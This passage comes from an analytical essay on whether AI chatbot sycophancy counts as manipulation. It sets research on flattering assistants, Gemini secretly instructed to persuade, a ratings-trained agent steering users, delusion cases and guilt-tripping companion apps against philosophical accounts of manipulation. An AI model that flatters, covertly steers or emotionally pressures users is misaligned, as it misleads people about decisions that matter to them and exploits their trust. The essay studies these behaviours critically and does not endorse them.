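2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true claim and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it gives whatever report best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make one up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
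4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of π, the probability that the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply, and counted how many users became 99% sure of a false claim. The simulated users assumed that the chatbot was impartial, so each report multiplied their odds by 1.5 in favour of the claim it supported. They reached 99% once they had heard twelve more reports for the false claim than against it. Almost none did so with an impartial chatbot, but the rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1. At π = 1 it was one half, because the reports then contained no information and the user's first stated opinion determined which claim she came to believe.

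Making the chatbot truthful helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the plan is flawed, but the user says it is sound. An impartial chatbot would report a fact in the plan's favour 40% of the time. A flattering one that can only report true facts does so 64% of the time, because it needs only one of its two facts to be favourable. When she says the plan is flawed, the flattering chatbot reports a favourable fact only 16% of the time. But once she is more than about 71% sure that the plan is sound, she says so often enough that most of the true facts the chatbot reports favour the plan.

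The researchers then told the user everything about how the chatbot chooses its reports except the value of π, which she had to estimate as she went along. Far fewer users ended up deluded, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. When π was above 0.5, the flattery became so obvious that users learned to discount it. Truthful flattery misled these informed users more often than invented facts did, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

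The danger to informed users is small, however. Someone who reasons perfectly and correctly understands how her source behaves will rarely be 99% sure of something false. In this model, averaged over all levels of flattery, at most about 1 in 99 informed users can ever become that sure of the false claim. A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial lacks this protection because her assumption is wrong. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small rate matters when an assistant has a billion users.

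United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the model as "formal proof of what many suspected", namely that flattery is eroding people's grip on reality. But the work consists of simulations with no human participants, using numbers the researchers chose because they seemed plausible. The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, and she never gets bored and leaves. Real people can check other sources or stop talking to the chatbot, but they also reason less well than she does, so the model doesn't show whether they are safer or more at risk. It does establish that a person can drift into a false belief without being stupid or careless.

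### Models told to manipulate

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a different kind of influence in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one side. It was also told either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, or not to deceive the participant. A comparison group instead read cards that favoured one side.

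The table shows the percentage of people initially opposed to the promoted side who switched to it. The percentages come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a secret goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

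On investments, 60–62% of people who had talked to the model also staked a small bonus on their choice, compared with 52% of those who had not. The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies about policy when told to, and in 8.8% when only given a goal. Yet the extra tactics made no significant difference to how many people switched sides on policy or investment, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind. Much of the model's influence may therefore have come from ordinary argument, or from a conversation being more engaging than a set of cards.

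The DeepMind model was told to manipulate, and it pushed people toward a fixed position whatever they believed at the start. A model that has learned to flatter through training instead supports the view the user already leans toward. If Dana had written that she was giving up on the restaurant, Gemini with instructions to promote it would have tried to change her mind, while her own assistant would probably have praised her caution. Akbulut and colleagues did not include flattery among the eight tactics they counted, and an experiment that measures how many people switch sides would mostly miss its effects. Their results show that a current model can move people toward someone else's goal, but they are not evidence that approval training does so.

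A flattering assistant can also steer users toward outcomes they didn't choose. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant learned from user ratings alone to talk users out of their trips, though no user had asked for that. A deployer could give a flattering model a separate goal, such as selling the user a loan.

### Individual cases

The most serious reported harms come from individual cases, some of which have led to lawsuits. Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project, which had documented almost 300 people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. They describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.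 They also describe Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but continued to believe the chatbot for a time.

Transcripts of such conversations can show what a chatbot told someone and what he did next, but without a comparison group they can't show how common such breakdowns are or whether he would have had one anyway. Experiments have comparison groups, but researchers can't ethically put people at risk of psychosis or ruin, so they have instead demonstrated effects on things like apologies, confidence and small bets. Chandra and colleagues' model suggests how small effects could build up into severe ones, but they did not test it against real conversations. There is little direct evidence of how often flattery leads to a loss like Dana's, which is too serious to cause in an experiment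 and too ordinary to appear in a collection of delusions.

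## Manipulation as hidden influence or interference with reason

Influence can change someone's decision without being manipulative. A candid warning about the rent, for example, might have changed Dana's decision too. Some philosophers think influence is manipulative when the target can't see how it is affecting her. Others think it is manipulative when it makes her worse at acting on good reasons.

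### The hidden-influence account

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so, even if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision. The weaknesses can be biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, or one person's fears and hopes.

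Persuasion and coercion are more open than manipulation. A robber, for example, wants the victim to see the gun. People who discover that someone has manipulated them tend to feel "played", because they realise they did not understand their own motives at the time.

Deception is one kind of manipulation on this account. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who wants their partner to clean the house and falsely says that a mother is coming to visit. The partner knows that the visit is their reason for cleaning, but doesn't see that the claim was a strategy to get them to clean.

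### What Dana can and can't see

Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden when the target isn't conscious of the strategy behind it. Dana can see the praise, but that alone doesn't clear the assistant of manipulation. The partner also hears the whole lie, but can still be unaware of the strategy behind it.

She can see only part of the assistant's effect on her. If a friend asked why she signed the lease, she could truthfully answer that the assistant had called her plan strong. She would find it much harder to say how much the pleasure of hearing this had eased her doubts. Flattered participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the model as fair or honest, which suggests that they mistook flattery for an impartial opinion.

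Dana can't see the role of training while she reads. She could look up whether developers generally reward answers people like, but that wouldn't tell her whether this had shaped the answer on her screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a description of manipulation by Alan Strudler that fits her situation well, in which a chain of events changes a person's behaviour only because she is unaware of the chain. If Dana had known that earlier users' ratings had made the assistant likely to praise almost any plan, she would have had little reason to believe the praise.

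But hidden training can't be enough to make an answer manipulative, because Dana knows just as little about how training rewarded the assistant's correct answers and clear layout. On the full definition, the influence must also exploit a weakness. Flattery plausibly does, because it exploits people's wish to hear good news about their own ideas. This is clearer when a model singles out gullible users, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

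The company can hide a purpose only if it has one, as in the planned version, where the developer rewarded praise to keep users coming back while Dana assumed that the assistant was there to assess her plan. Some philosophers treat such concealment as the essence of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. Approval training would suit Whitfield's manipulator, because a company can always reply that it was only trying to give people answers they found helpful.

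In the other three versions, the developer had no such purpose to hide. The deployer's instruction to "be encouraging" is hidden in all four, but wanting a friendly tone is hardly a devious purpose.

So the best argument that the influence was hidden is that Dana didn't know why the assistant praised her plan. The definition also requires the influence to be intentional, and whether it was depends on whose intentions count.

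### Open manipulation

Many familiar kinds of manipulation happen in the open. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parents know what the teenager wants and how the nagging is supposed to work. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects several such cases to show that manipulation doesn't have to be covert.

In one case, which he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, a man is competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding his motive.

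Klenk's own example, Zaire, is closer to the case of flattery. She is an expert in online advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows what the advertisers are doing and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision anyway.

Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator in such cases has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. On their view, a target who notices the strategy can take it into account like any other influence. Some people who guilt-trip others may have tried to hide what they were doing, but Gorin's man isn't trying to hide anything. He sets out to make an alcoholic relapse, so it would be strange to defend the account by saying that he doesn't manipulate his rival because the rival knowingly gives in to a bad reason for drinking. Zaire is also aware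 of the influence on her, but she lacks the control over it that Susser and colleagues expect awareness to bring. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks similarly went on believing a chatbot for a time after they suspected it of flattering them.

Klenk has a further objection, which doesn't rely on intuitions about examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A car salesperson might try to sell a more expensive model by asking what the buyer's colleagues would think of it. On this account, whether that is manipulation depends on whether the buyer notices the trick, but Klenk thinks it should depend on what the salesperson does. He also worries that the account puts part of the blame on victims, who could have prevented the manipulation by being more alert.

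The objection is weaker if "manipulated" works like "deceived". Someone can lie without deceiving anybody, and the salesperson could likewise act manipulatively without manipulating the buyer. Klenk has some sympathy for this distinction, but he thinks that defenders of the hidden-influence account can't use it to defend the account, because they mean to describe the manipulator's behaviour. Defenders could also say that manipulation is influence which someone tries to hide, even if they fail. This definition would cover the salesperson but would be harder to apply to an assistant, since someone would have to be trying to hide the influence.

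### Harmless influence that nobody notices

Some hidden influence is innocent. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists in an operation without the patient noticing. The nurse affects the patient but doesn't manipulate them. Susser and colleagues can accept this, because the nurse isn't exploiting a weakness in how the patient makes decisions.

A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is a harder case. Customers tend to take what they see first, and most don't notice the arrangement. Susser and colleagues call this "plausibly manipulative", but add that the benefit might justify it. By contrast, they don't regard nutrition labels as manipulative, since labels encourage people to stop and think.

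Their account therefore doesn't require the target to end up worse off. Even if Dana's plan had been sound and she had needed the assistant's flattery to act on it, the flattery could still have been manipulative. This seems right, because she would still have based her decision on praise that she would probably have received for a bad plan too.

### Do users notice the flattery?

Whether flattery is hidden is partly an empirical question. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many of the users who wrote them had noticed the flattery, often because answers opened with stock phrases such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect".

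Some users had tested for it by giving ChatGPT ideas they knew to be bad, pretending to be someone else, putting their question to another company's model, or asking the question again with a different slant to see whether the answer changed. One user who relied heavily on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately suggested weak business logic and found that ChatGPT supported every suggestion.

Other users recognized the flattery only after it had influenced them. One was deeply convinced that a project would succeed, then lost all motivation after concluding that this confidence had come from flattery. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague and was told that the colleague had been disrespectful and that the user's feelings were completely justified. The user later decided that there had been no real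 conflict and that following the advice would have created one. On the hidden-influence account, discovering the flattery afterwards doesn't undo the manipulation, because the test is whether the target understood the influence while it was working.

Few users mentioned the role of training. The researchers estimate that about 0.05% of the discussion named training on human feedback as the main cause of sycophancy, while about 8% concerned custom instructions to reduce it. These estimates come from counting keywords, and people can know about training without mentioning it. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the study shows that some users notice flattery but can't show what proportion do.

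It also makes the word "easily" hard to apply. In one sense, Dana could easily have become aware of the flattery, since it would have taken her a minute to paste in her plan as if a stranger had written it and ask for its weak points. But she would have had to suspect the assistant first, and thinking about her own motives wouldn't have suggested the test. The influence is hidden, in any useful sense of the word, from someone who has never heard of sycophantic chatbots, but not from the startup founder on Reddit.

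### Warning labels

If manipulation has to be hidden, a company might be able to end it just by telling people about it, for example with a label in the app saying "This assistant may flatter you".

Dana would learn from the label that flattery was possible, but not whether this answer was flattering or how far to discount it. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, even ideal reasoners who knew how a chatbot might flatter them were sometimes misled. A vaguer label, such as "This assistant can make mistakes", would be worse, because it suggests that the errors are as likely to be discouraging as encouraging. To make the influence properly visible, a label would need to include information such as how often the assistant praises bad plans.

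Wide public knowledge has the same limits. Most people know that advertisers want to sell them things, but they can't tell from this which advertisement has changed their mind.

Klenk regards this as a practical reason to reject the account. Governments usually find it easier to educate the public than to regulate companies, and the account implies that enough education could eliminate manipulation. He thinks this is the wrong lesson to draw from widespread manipulation. Even if he is right, labels can help users protect themselves. But a company that keeps rewarding flattery after adding a label hasn't changed what it does to users, and those who overlook or forget the label are no better off.

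### Bypassing reason

Hidden influence seems objectionable partly because people can't reason about something they don't notice. This suggests defining manipulation more directly, as influence that bypasses a person's reason. The usual examples are hypnosis and subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice supposedly makes people want a drink. These methods are probably much less effective than most people imagine, but they would clearly be manipulative if they worked.

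As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this standard is too strict. Guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration all leave the target thinking about what to do. Dana also deliberates throughout. She reads the answer, considers what it says about the menu and her preparation, and takes it as a reason to go ahead. If manipulation has to bypass reason, then Dana wasn't manipulated, but neither was Janice.

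A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a person's deliberation as manipulation, but this includes too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may give smokers no new information, and asking a child "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" appeals to feelings more than to facts. Neither is obviously manipulative. A defender could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but would then have to say which ones, and that is close to the original question.

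Praise is especially hard to classify because it can work in two ways at once. "Your plan is strong" is pleasant to hear, and the pleasure might make Dana less inclined to look for problems. The statement is also testimony from a source that seems to know about business, and relying on competent testimony is a normal part of reasoning. An account limited to non-rational influence would therefore leave out the effect of the testimony, which may well have done more damage than the pleasure.

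Dana's deliberation doesn't rule out manipulation if manipulation can leave a person's autonomy intact. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that it can, and that researchers must test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume that it does by definition.

### Undermining reason

Several philosophers hold that manipulation worsens a person's reasoning without necessarily bypassing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four versions of this idea.

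Joseph Raz argues that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This fits Dana's case in one respect, because the assistant took away none of her options and she could still have kept her savings in the bank. Whether the rest fits depends on what counts as perverting the way she reached her decision. She consulted an adviser and weighed its opinion, which is normally sensible, and the process went wrong only because the adviser was unreliable.

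Jason Hanna holds that at least some kinds of manipulation involve intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. The assistant's praise made Dana's deliberation worse because she stopped considering the rent. The praise was a non-rational means if she responded to the pleasure it gave her rather than to its content.

Gorin describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. This description fits approval training very well. If Dana had presented the plan as a stranger's and asked for its weak points, the assistant would have answered differently, even though the reasons for and against the plan would have been the same. At least in Dana's conversation, the praise depended more on what a user was likely to approve of than on whether the plan would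 work.

Real assistants usually fall in between, because developers reward accuracy as well as approval. Gorin's description sets no threshold for how poorly an influence must track reasons to count as manipulation.

Massimo Renzo gives the most developed version. He holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that they fall short. They may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator exploits the victim's capacity to reason rather than disabling it.

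### How careful reasoning can make things worse

A small calculation shows how this could happen to Dana. Suppose she starts by thinking her plan is as likely to be sound as flawed. She assumes the assistant is an honest adviser that would call 95% of sound plans strong but only 10% of flawed ones. If it calls her plan strong, she should then multiply her odds by 95/10, or 9.5, and be about 90% sure the plan is sound.

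Suppose the assistant actually praises 95% of sound plans and 76% of flawed ones, the rate of flattery in the earlier example. Its praise should then multiply her odds that the plan is sound by only 95/76, or 1.25, and leave her about 56% sure.

Suppose Dana is conscientious and asks again in a new conversation. If she treats the second round of praise as independent evidence, she will end up about 99% sure. A lazier person who skimmed the first answer and gave it little weight would have stayed much closer to the truth, so Dana's care in weighing the praise as evidence makes her error worse.

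Her mistake is about the source, not about how to use evidence. Other kinds of care would have protected her, such as comparing the rent with a realistic number of customers or trying the stranger test. Renzo's idea applies only to reasoning that assumes the assistant is honest, but people who ask an adviser for help normally do assume this.

### Which reasons count?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accounts of this kind are hard to assess until their defenders say which reasons they mean. A person can have reasons because of the facts, whether or not she knows them, or because of what she believes. She can also have moral reasons that conflict with her own interests.

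The choice affects how the account applies to Dana. The facts about the rent gave her a strong reason not to open the restaurant, and the praise led her away from that reason. But opening was reasonable given what she believed after reading the answer, so she responded well to the reasons she thought she had. If only her own interests count, the account also leaves out her moral reason not to give her brother a confident assurance she couldn't support.

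Dana's goals matter too. She might rather have tried and failed than never tried. Encouragement would then have helped her act on one of her reasons while hiding another from her.

She asked whether the plan was sound, so it's reasonable to treat the reasons that bear on that question as the relevant ones, and the rent is one of them. It's less clear which reasons are relevant when people use an assistant for comfort. Some users in the Reddit study valued ChatGPT's validation during a crisis or after an abusive relationship, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Someone in that position may have good reason to want reassurance before an accurate assessment. An assistant that reassures them isn't necessarily interfering with their reasons, even if it praises them more than the facts warrant.

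### Verdicts on the restaurant case

The accounts of Susser and colleagues, Hanna, Gorin and Renzo require some kind of intention or deliberateness. Without that requirement, these and the other accounts imply the following verdicts.

| Account | Did the flattery manipulate Dana? |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if she didn't realise that the assistant was flattering her |
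| Bypassing reason | No, because she deliberated throughout |
| Raz | Yes, if relying on a flattering adviser "perverts" a decision |
| Hanna | Yes, if the pleasure of the praise, and not just its content, made her overlook the rent |
| Gorin | Yes, because the answer didn't track the reasons against the plan |
| Renzo | Yes, because it led her to act against her reasons by exploiting her own reasoning |

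Without intent, each verdict is the same in all four versions of the case.

Without an intent requirement, however, Renzo's account would wrongly count an honest mistake as manipulation. Suppose an honest accountant had misread Dana's figures and told her that the plan was sound. The accountant would have interfered with her reasoning just as much as the assistant did. Gorin's account fits this case better, because the accountant was at least trying to follow the figures and would have given a stranger the same answer.

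## Manipulation as trickery, induced mistakes or pressure

The honest accountant leaves Dana with a false belief, but few people would say that the accountant tricked her. Philosophers who think of manipulation as trickery try to explain how tricking someone differs from honestly causing a false belief. Their accounts cover more than lies, because someone can also trick a person into feeling the wrong emotion or paying attention to the wrong thing. Other philosophers think of manipulation as a kind of pressure, starting from examples such as nagging and emotional blackmail, which often involve no trick.

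### The trickery account

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting levers in another person's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to those relevant to her decision. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

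Claudia Mills has a narrower version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle objects that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. In one of his examples, Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose where they eat. Gretel already knows what he wants, so she learns nothing new from the sulking, but it makes her give his wishes more weight than she should.

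Anne Barnhill uses similar ideals but adds a condition about the target's interests. She defines manipulation as making someone fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically bad for that person, or likely to be bad for them in their situation.

### The faults that flattery produces

Flattery can move several of these levers at once. The assistant gave Dana a false belief by calling her plan strong. Mills's description also fits, at least on the surface, because the assistant presented a good menu as a reason to expect success, although no menu could make up for the rent.

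Dana's confidence is also misplaced. On Noggle's view, hope is appropriate only if the belief behind it is true, and Dana's belief is false. She may deserve some of her pride, since she may well have prepared carefully, but that doesn't justify feeling calm about the rent.

The answer also drew Dana's attention away from the flaw. Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation, as when a charity's fundraisers don't mention how much of the money goes on overheads. He also adopts the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions determine what people notice. If Dana is proud of her menu, she will probably keep thinking about it.

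Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, doubts that following one's attention is always a fault. A cafeteria customer who takes the salad in front of him may be sensibly saving time on a short lunch break. That seems right, but Dana's case is different because she had asked whether her plan was sound, and the rent was the most important part of the answer.

Cohen also denies that all deception is manipulation. He imagines a stranger asking a man in a bad mood whether a street leads to the market. The man knows it does, but says he has no idea so that the stranger will go away. He is lying, but the lie doesn't require him to understand the stranger's mind or involve the stranger in a scheme. By the same reasoning, an assistant that invented a figure for local rents would mislead Dana without manipulating her.

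Flattery is a better candidate because it works through people's reactions. Mills says a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", caring about whether they work rather than whether they are good. Approval training comes close to this, since it favours sentences for their effect on ratings.

### Faulty by whose standard?

Defenders of the trickery account disagree about how to judge whether a belief, emotion or reason is faulty. Mills and Noggle hold that the influencer must regard it as faulty, while others, including Jason Hanna, hold that it must actually be faulty. Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

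Noggle has two main arguments for using the influencer's standard. One is that lying works this way, since someone who says what she believes isn't lying, even if she is wrong. The other is that a rule against manipulation is only useful if people can tell when they are breaking it. An influencer knows what she thinks is true or appropriate, even though she may not know what actually is.

Dana's assurance to her brother supports this view. If an actual fault were enough for manipulation, she would have manipulated him, which seems wrong because she was only telling him what she believed.

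Judging manipulation by the influencer's own standard also has awkward results. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because the racist thinks the fear is justified. Noggle would condemn him for the racism instead. Werner (2024) argues that an account centred on the influencer must depend partly on whether the influencer's beliefs about the ideal are valid. Without such a limit, a company could avoid the charge of manipulation if its staff believed its advertising.

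The dispute matters more when the influencer is a trained model, because the model may have no settled belief about the plan. One could treat its answer to the stranger test, which would begin with the rent, as its real view, since there is less to gain from flattery there. The praise would then be faulty by the model's own standard. But one could also say that the model has no view and only tends to answer different prompts differently, in which case the praise can't be judged by the influencer's standard.

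The influencer's standard also gives a perverse result when approval training is more thorough. Suppose a developer trained a model so heavily on approval that it called Dana's plan strong whoever asked and however they asked. There would no longer be any sign that the model had a more accurate view of the plan, so its praise would look sincere. The standard would therefore count it as less manipulative than a model with less of this training, even though its advice would be worse.

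Noggle's second argument also fails here. He admits that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone is manipulating. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, they would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be and already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle therefore recommends teaching people to examine their own intentions. It is far from clear that a language model can do this reliably, and the developer can't do it for the model, because nobody at the company had an opinion about Dana's plan.

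Judging the fault by the facts avoids these problems, because the rent is too high whatever the model believes. But as with Renzo's account, honest mistakes then count as manipulation unless manipulation also requires intent.

### Is the fault bad for the target?

Dana's case meets Barnhill's condition because false confidence in a business plan is typically bad for someone who is about to invest her savings in it. The condition concerns what is typical or likely, so the praise would still have been manipulative if a famous critic's chance visit in the first week had filled every table for a year.

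The condition may matter when someone exaggerates to help a person do something worthwhile. A beginner who hears that her guitar playing is better than it is may practise more and become a good player. Noggle's 1996 account would count this as manipulation if the speaker knew the praise was false. Barnhill's might not, because the false belief could well be good for the player.

But people can also manipulate someone for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, who uses a manipulative tactic to stop Tonya from returning to an abusive partner. Many people would think he was right to do so, but that it would have been better to find another way. An account based only on Tonya's interests has trouble explaining why the manipulation is regrettable.

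### A definition made for AI

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges a model's statement by its effect on people, without asking what the model believes. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person further from the choice she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

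Someone is in semi-ideal conditions when two things are true:

- She has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet.
- She has had enough time to think, given how difficult the question or choice is.

Tarsney doesn't assume that under these conditions she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He wants conditions that researchers could roughly create, so that they could observe what people endorse without deciding for them what is rational or good. Otherwise, he argues, a developer could justify having an assistant exaggerate the benefits of exercise to people who ought to exercise more.

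The informed Dana "endorses" a choice if she would approve of it for the actual Dana, in her actual circumstances. This may not be the choice she would make for herself. For instance, the actual Dana might do best to gather more information, which the informed Dana already has.

Suppose Dana would put the chance that her plan is sound at 10% if she saw figures on local rents, seasonal takings and how full new restaurants usually are, and had a month to think. In the earlier calculation, the assistant's praise raised her estimate from 50% to 90%. This moved her from 40 to 80 percentage points away from her informed estimate, so under the definition the praise was deceptive about whether the plan was sound.

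The praise was also manipulative if Dana would have waited without it and would have preferred waiting had she been informed. But if she would rather have tried and failed than never tried, she might still have endorsed opening had she been informed. In that case, the praise would have been deceptive about the plan but would not have manipulated her decision to open.

The case is harder if Dana would have opened the restaurant anyway. The assistant then failed to stop her but didn't move her further from the choice she would endorse. Such cases could be common, because in several of the experiments described earlier, flattery preserved people's confidence more than it raised it. An older definition has the same difficulty. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) explains that the political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation as deceptive influence that goes against what the target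 would otherwise have wanted, but flattery usually goes along with what the target wants.

Tarsney's definition can partly handle this because it applies to each choice separately. Even if Dana was already determined to open, the praise may have led her to reassure her brother or skip a visit to an accountant, and it could be manipulative with respect to those choices.

In principle, researchers could test a whole model by comparing the choices people make without it, those they make after using it and those they endorse once fully informed. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, so he proposes automated checks instead.

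### Is behaviour enough?

Because the definition leaves out what happens inside the model, it does not distinguish flattery from honest error. Under it, an assistant that invented a low figure for the rent would manipulate Dana if the figure led her to sign the lease. Cohen's example of the man in a bad mood suggests that such a definition is incomplete.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger makes a similar criticism of Tarsney's definition of deception. Berger argues that purely behavioural definitions don't match what people normally mean by strategic deception. They include simple and less dangerous cases, and they give researchers little idea what to look for inside a model.

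Berger's alternative uses loose counterparts of beliefs and desires, meaning any states that guide a system's behaviour roughly as beliefs and desires guide a person's. Strategic deception then requires the system to represent a claim as false, to have the goal that someone believes it, and to behave as it does because of these states. The stranger test gives some evidence that Dana's assistant represented the flaw, but none that it had the goal of making her believe the plan was sound. If training gave the assistant any goal, that goal may have been approval, with her false belief as a side effect.

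Tarsney can reply that he is trying to protect people, and that bad advice can ruin Dana whatever its cause. He openly proposes a stricter standard than people apply to each other, partly because an AI system can influence so many people at once. This is a good reply about which answers a regulator should worry about, but it is less convincing about whether the assistant did to Dana what a human manipulator does.

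### Manipulation as pressure

Trickery doesn't explain every familiar case of manipulation. When a teenager nags for a phone, the parents may give in just to stop the nagging, without believing anything false.

The pressure account places manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts a great deal. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor has neither persuaded nor forced him, and the account treats such cases as central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most defenders of the account think only that some manipulation is pressure, so an influence without pressure could still be manipulative.

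Cohen argues that the amount of pressure can't distinguish manipulation from coercion. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat someone up unless he hands over his shoes, and a rich man offers the same person a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to refuse, but only the threat is coercive.

### Are charm and praise pressure?

Lists of manipulative tactics often include flattery and charm. The publisher's summary of Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025), for example, mentions both alongside nagging and emotional blackmail. But it isn't obvious that flattery and charm exert any pressure.

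Pressure normally makes one option worse for a person than another. The teenager, for example, stops nagging only if the parents buy the phone. Dana's assistant didn't penalize caution in this way, since it would probably have praised her for giving up too. If a person gets approval whatever she decides, that approval can't push her toward one decision, however pleasant it is.

Praise could become pressure if it were conditional. If an assistant turned cold whenever a user disagreed with it, a user who had come to depend on its warmth might give in. Praise can also make a user feel indebted. If the deployer had the assistant compliment Dana at length and then recommend the firm's own loan, Dana might feel rude refusing it. In the restaurant case, though, the assistant asked for nothing.

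### Weakness of will and the mistake account

If manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, it's puzzling that people use one word for both. Noggle offered a solution in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and developed it in his 2025 book. On his mistake account, manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery leads her into a faulty mental state, while pressure leads her into weakness of will (akrasia), where she does what she herself judges to be the worse choice. Parents who think the phone is a bad idea but buy it for a quiet evening make this second kind of mistake.

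Cohen doubts that giving in to manipulative pressure is always a mistake. In one of his examples, a couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want. The other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The reluctant parent gives in, correctly judging that going is now better than disappointing the children. Cohen thinks the pressure was manipulative even though the parent was wise to give in.

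Noggle's 1996 paper answers cases like this by excluding influence that changes a person's situation but not her mind, which he compared to herding cattle as opposed to riding a horse. The children's cheering changed the parent's options, so it would fall under this exclusion. But Cohen points out that Noggle's later work includes some influence through a person's surroundings, such as a cafeteria's layout, which makes this answer harder to use.

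Another of Cohen's examples is harder to dismiss. A friend can't make up her mind, although everyone can see which option is best by her own standards and that she will eventually choose it. Someone who cares about her hurries and irritates her until she shouts out the right answer. The pressure affected her thinking, but she still chose what she thought best. Noggle could deny that this was manipulation because it moved her toward her ideals. How convincing that is depends mostly on how manipulative the prodding seems in the first place.

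Dana's case doesn't depend on this dispute. Once she believed that the plan was sound, she judged it best to open the restaurant, so she showed no weakness of will in doing so. If the mistake account applies to her, it is because of her false belief and misplaced attention.

### Apps that plead with users to stay

Some AI products do pressure users. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. They had a GPT model play the user. After four replies from the app's chatbot, they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 responses from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

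One tactic, called emotional neglect, implies that the user will hurt the chatbot by leaving. Another presses the user to stay and answer questions. In a third, the chatbot keeps talking as though the user had not said goodbye.

A plea of this kind puts pressure on the user by making it feel unkind to leave. If she meant to go to bed and stays out of guilt, she may be acting against her own judgment, as the mistake account requires. Making her feel guilty may also be a trick, unless a chatbot really can suffer when someone logs off. The hidden-influence account fits less well, because the user can plainly see the plea.

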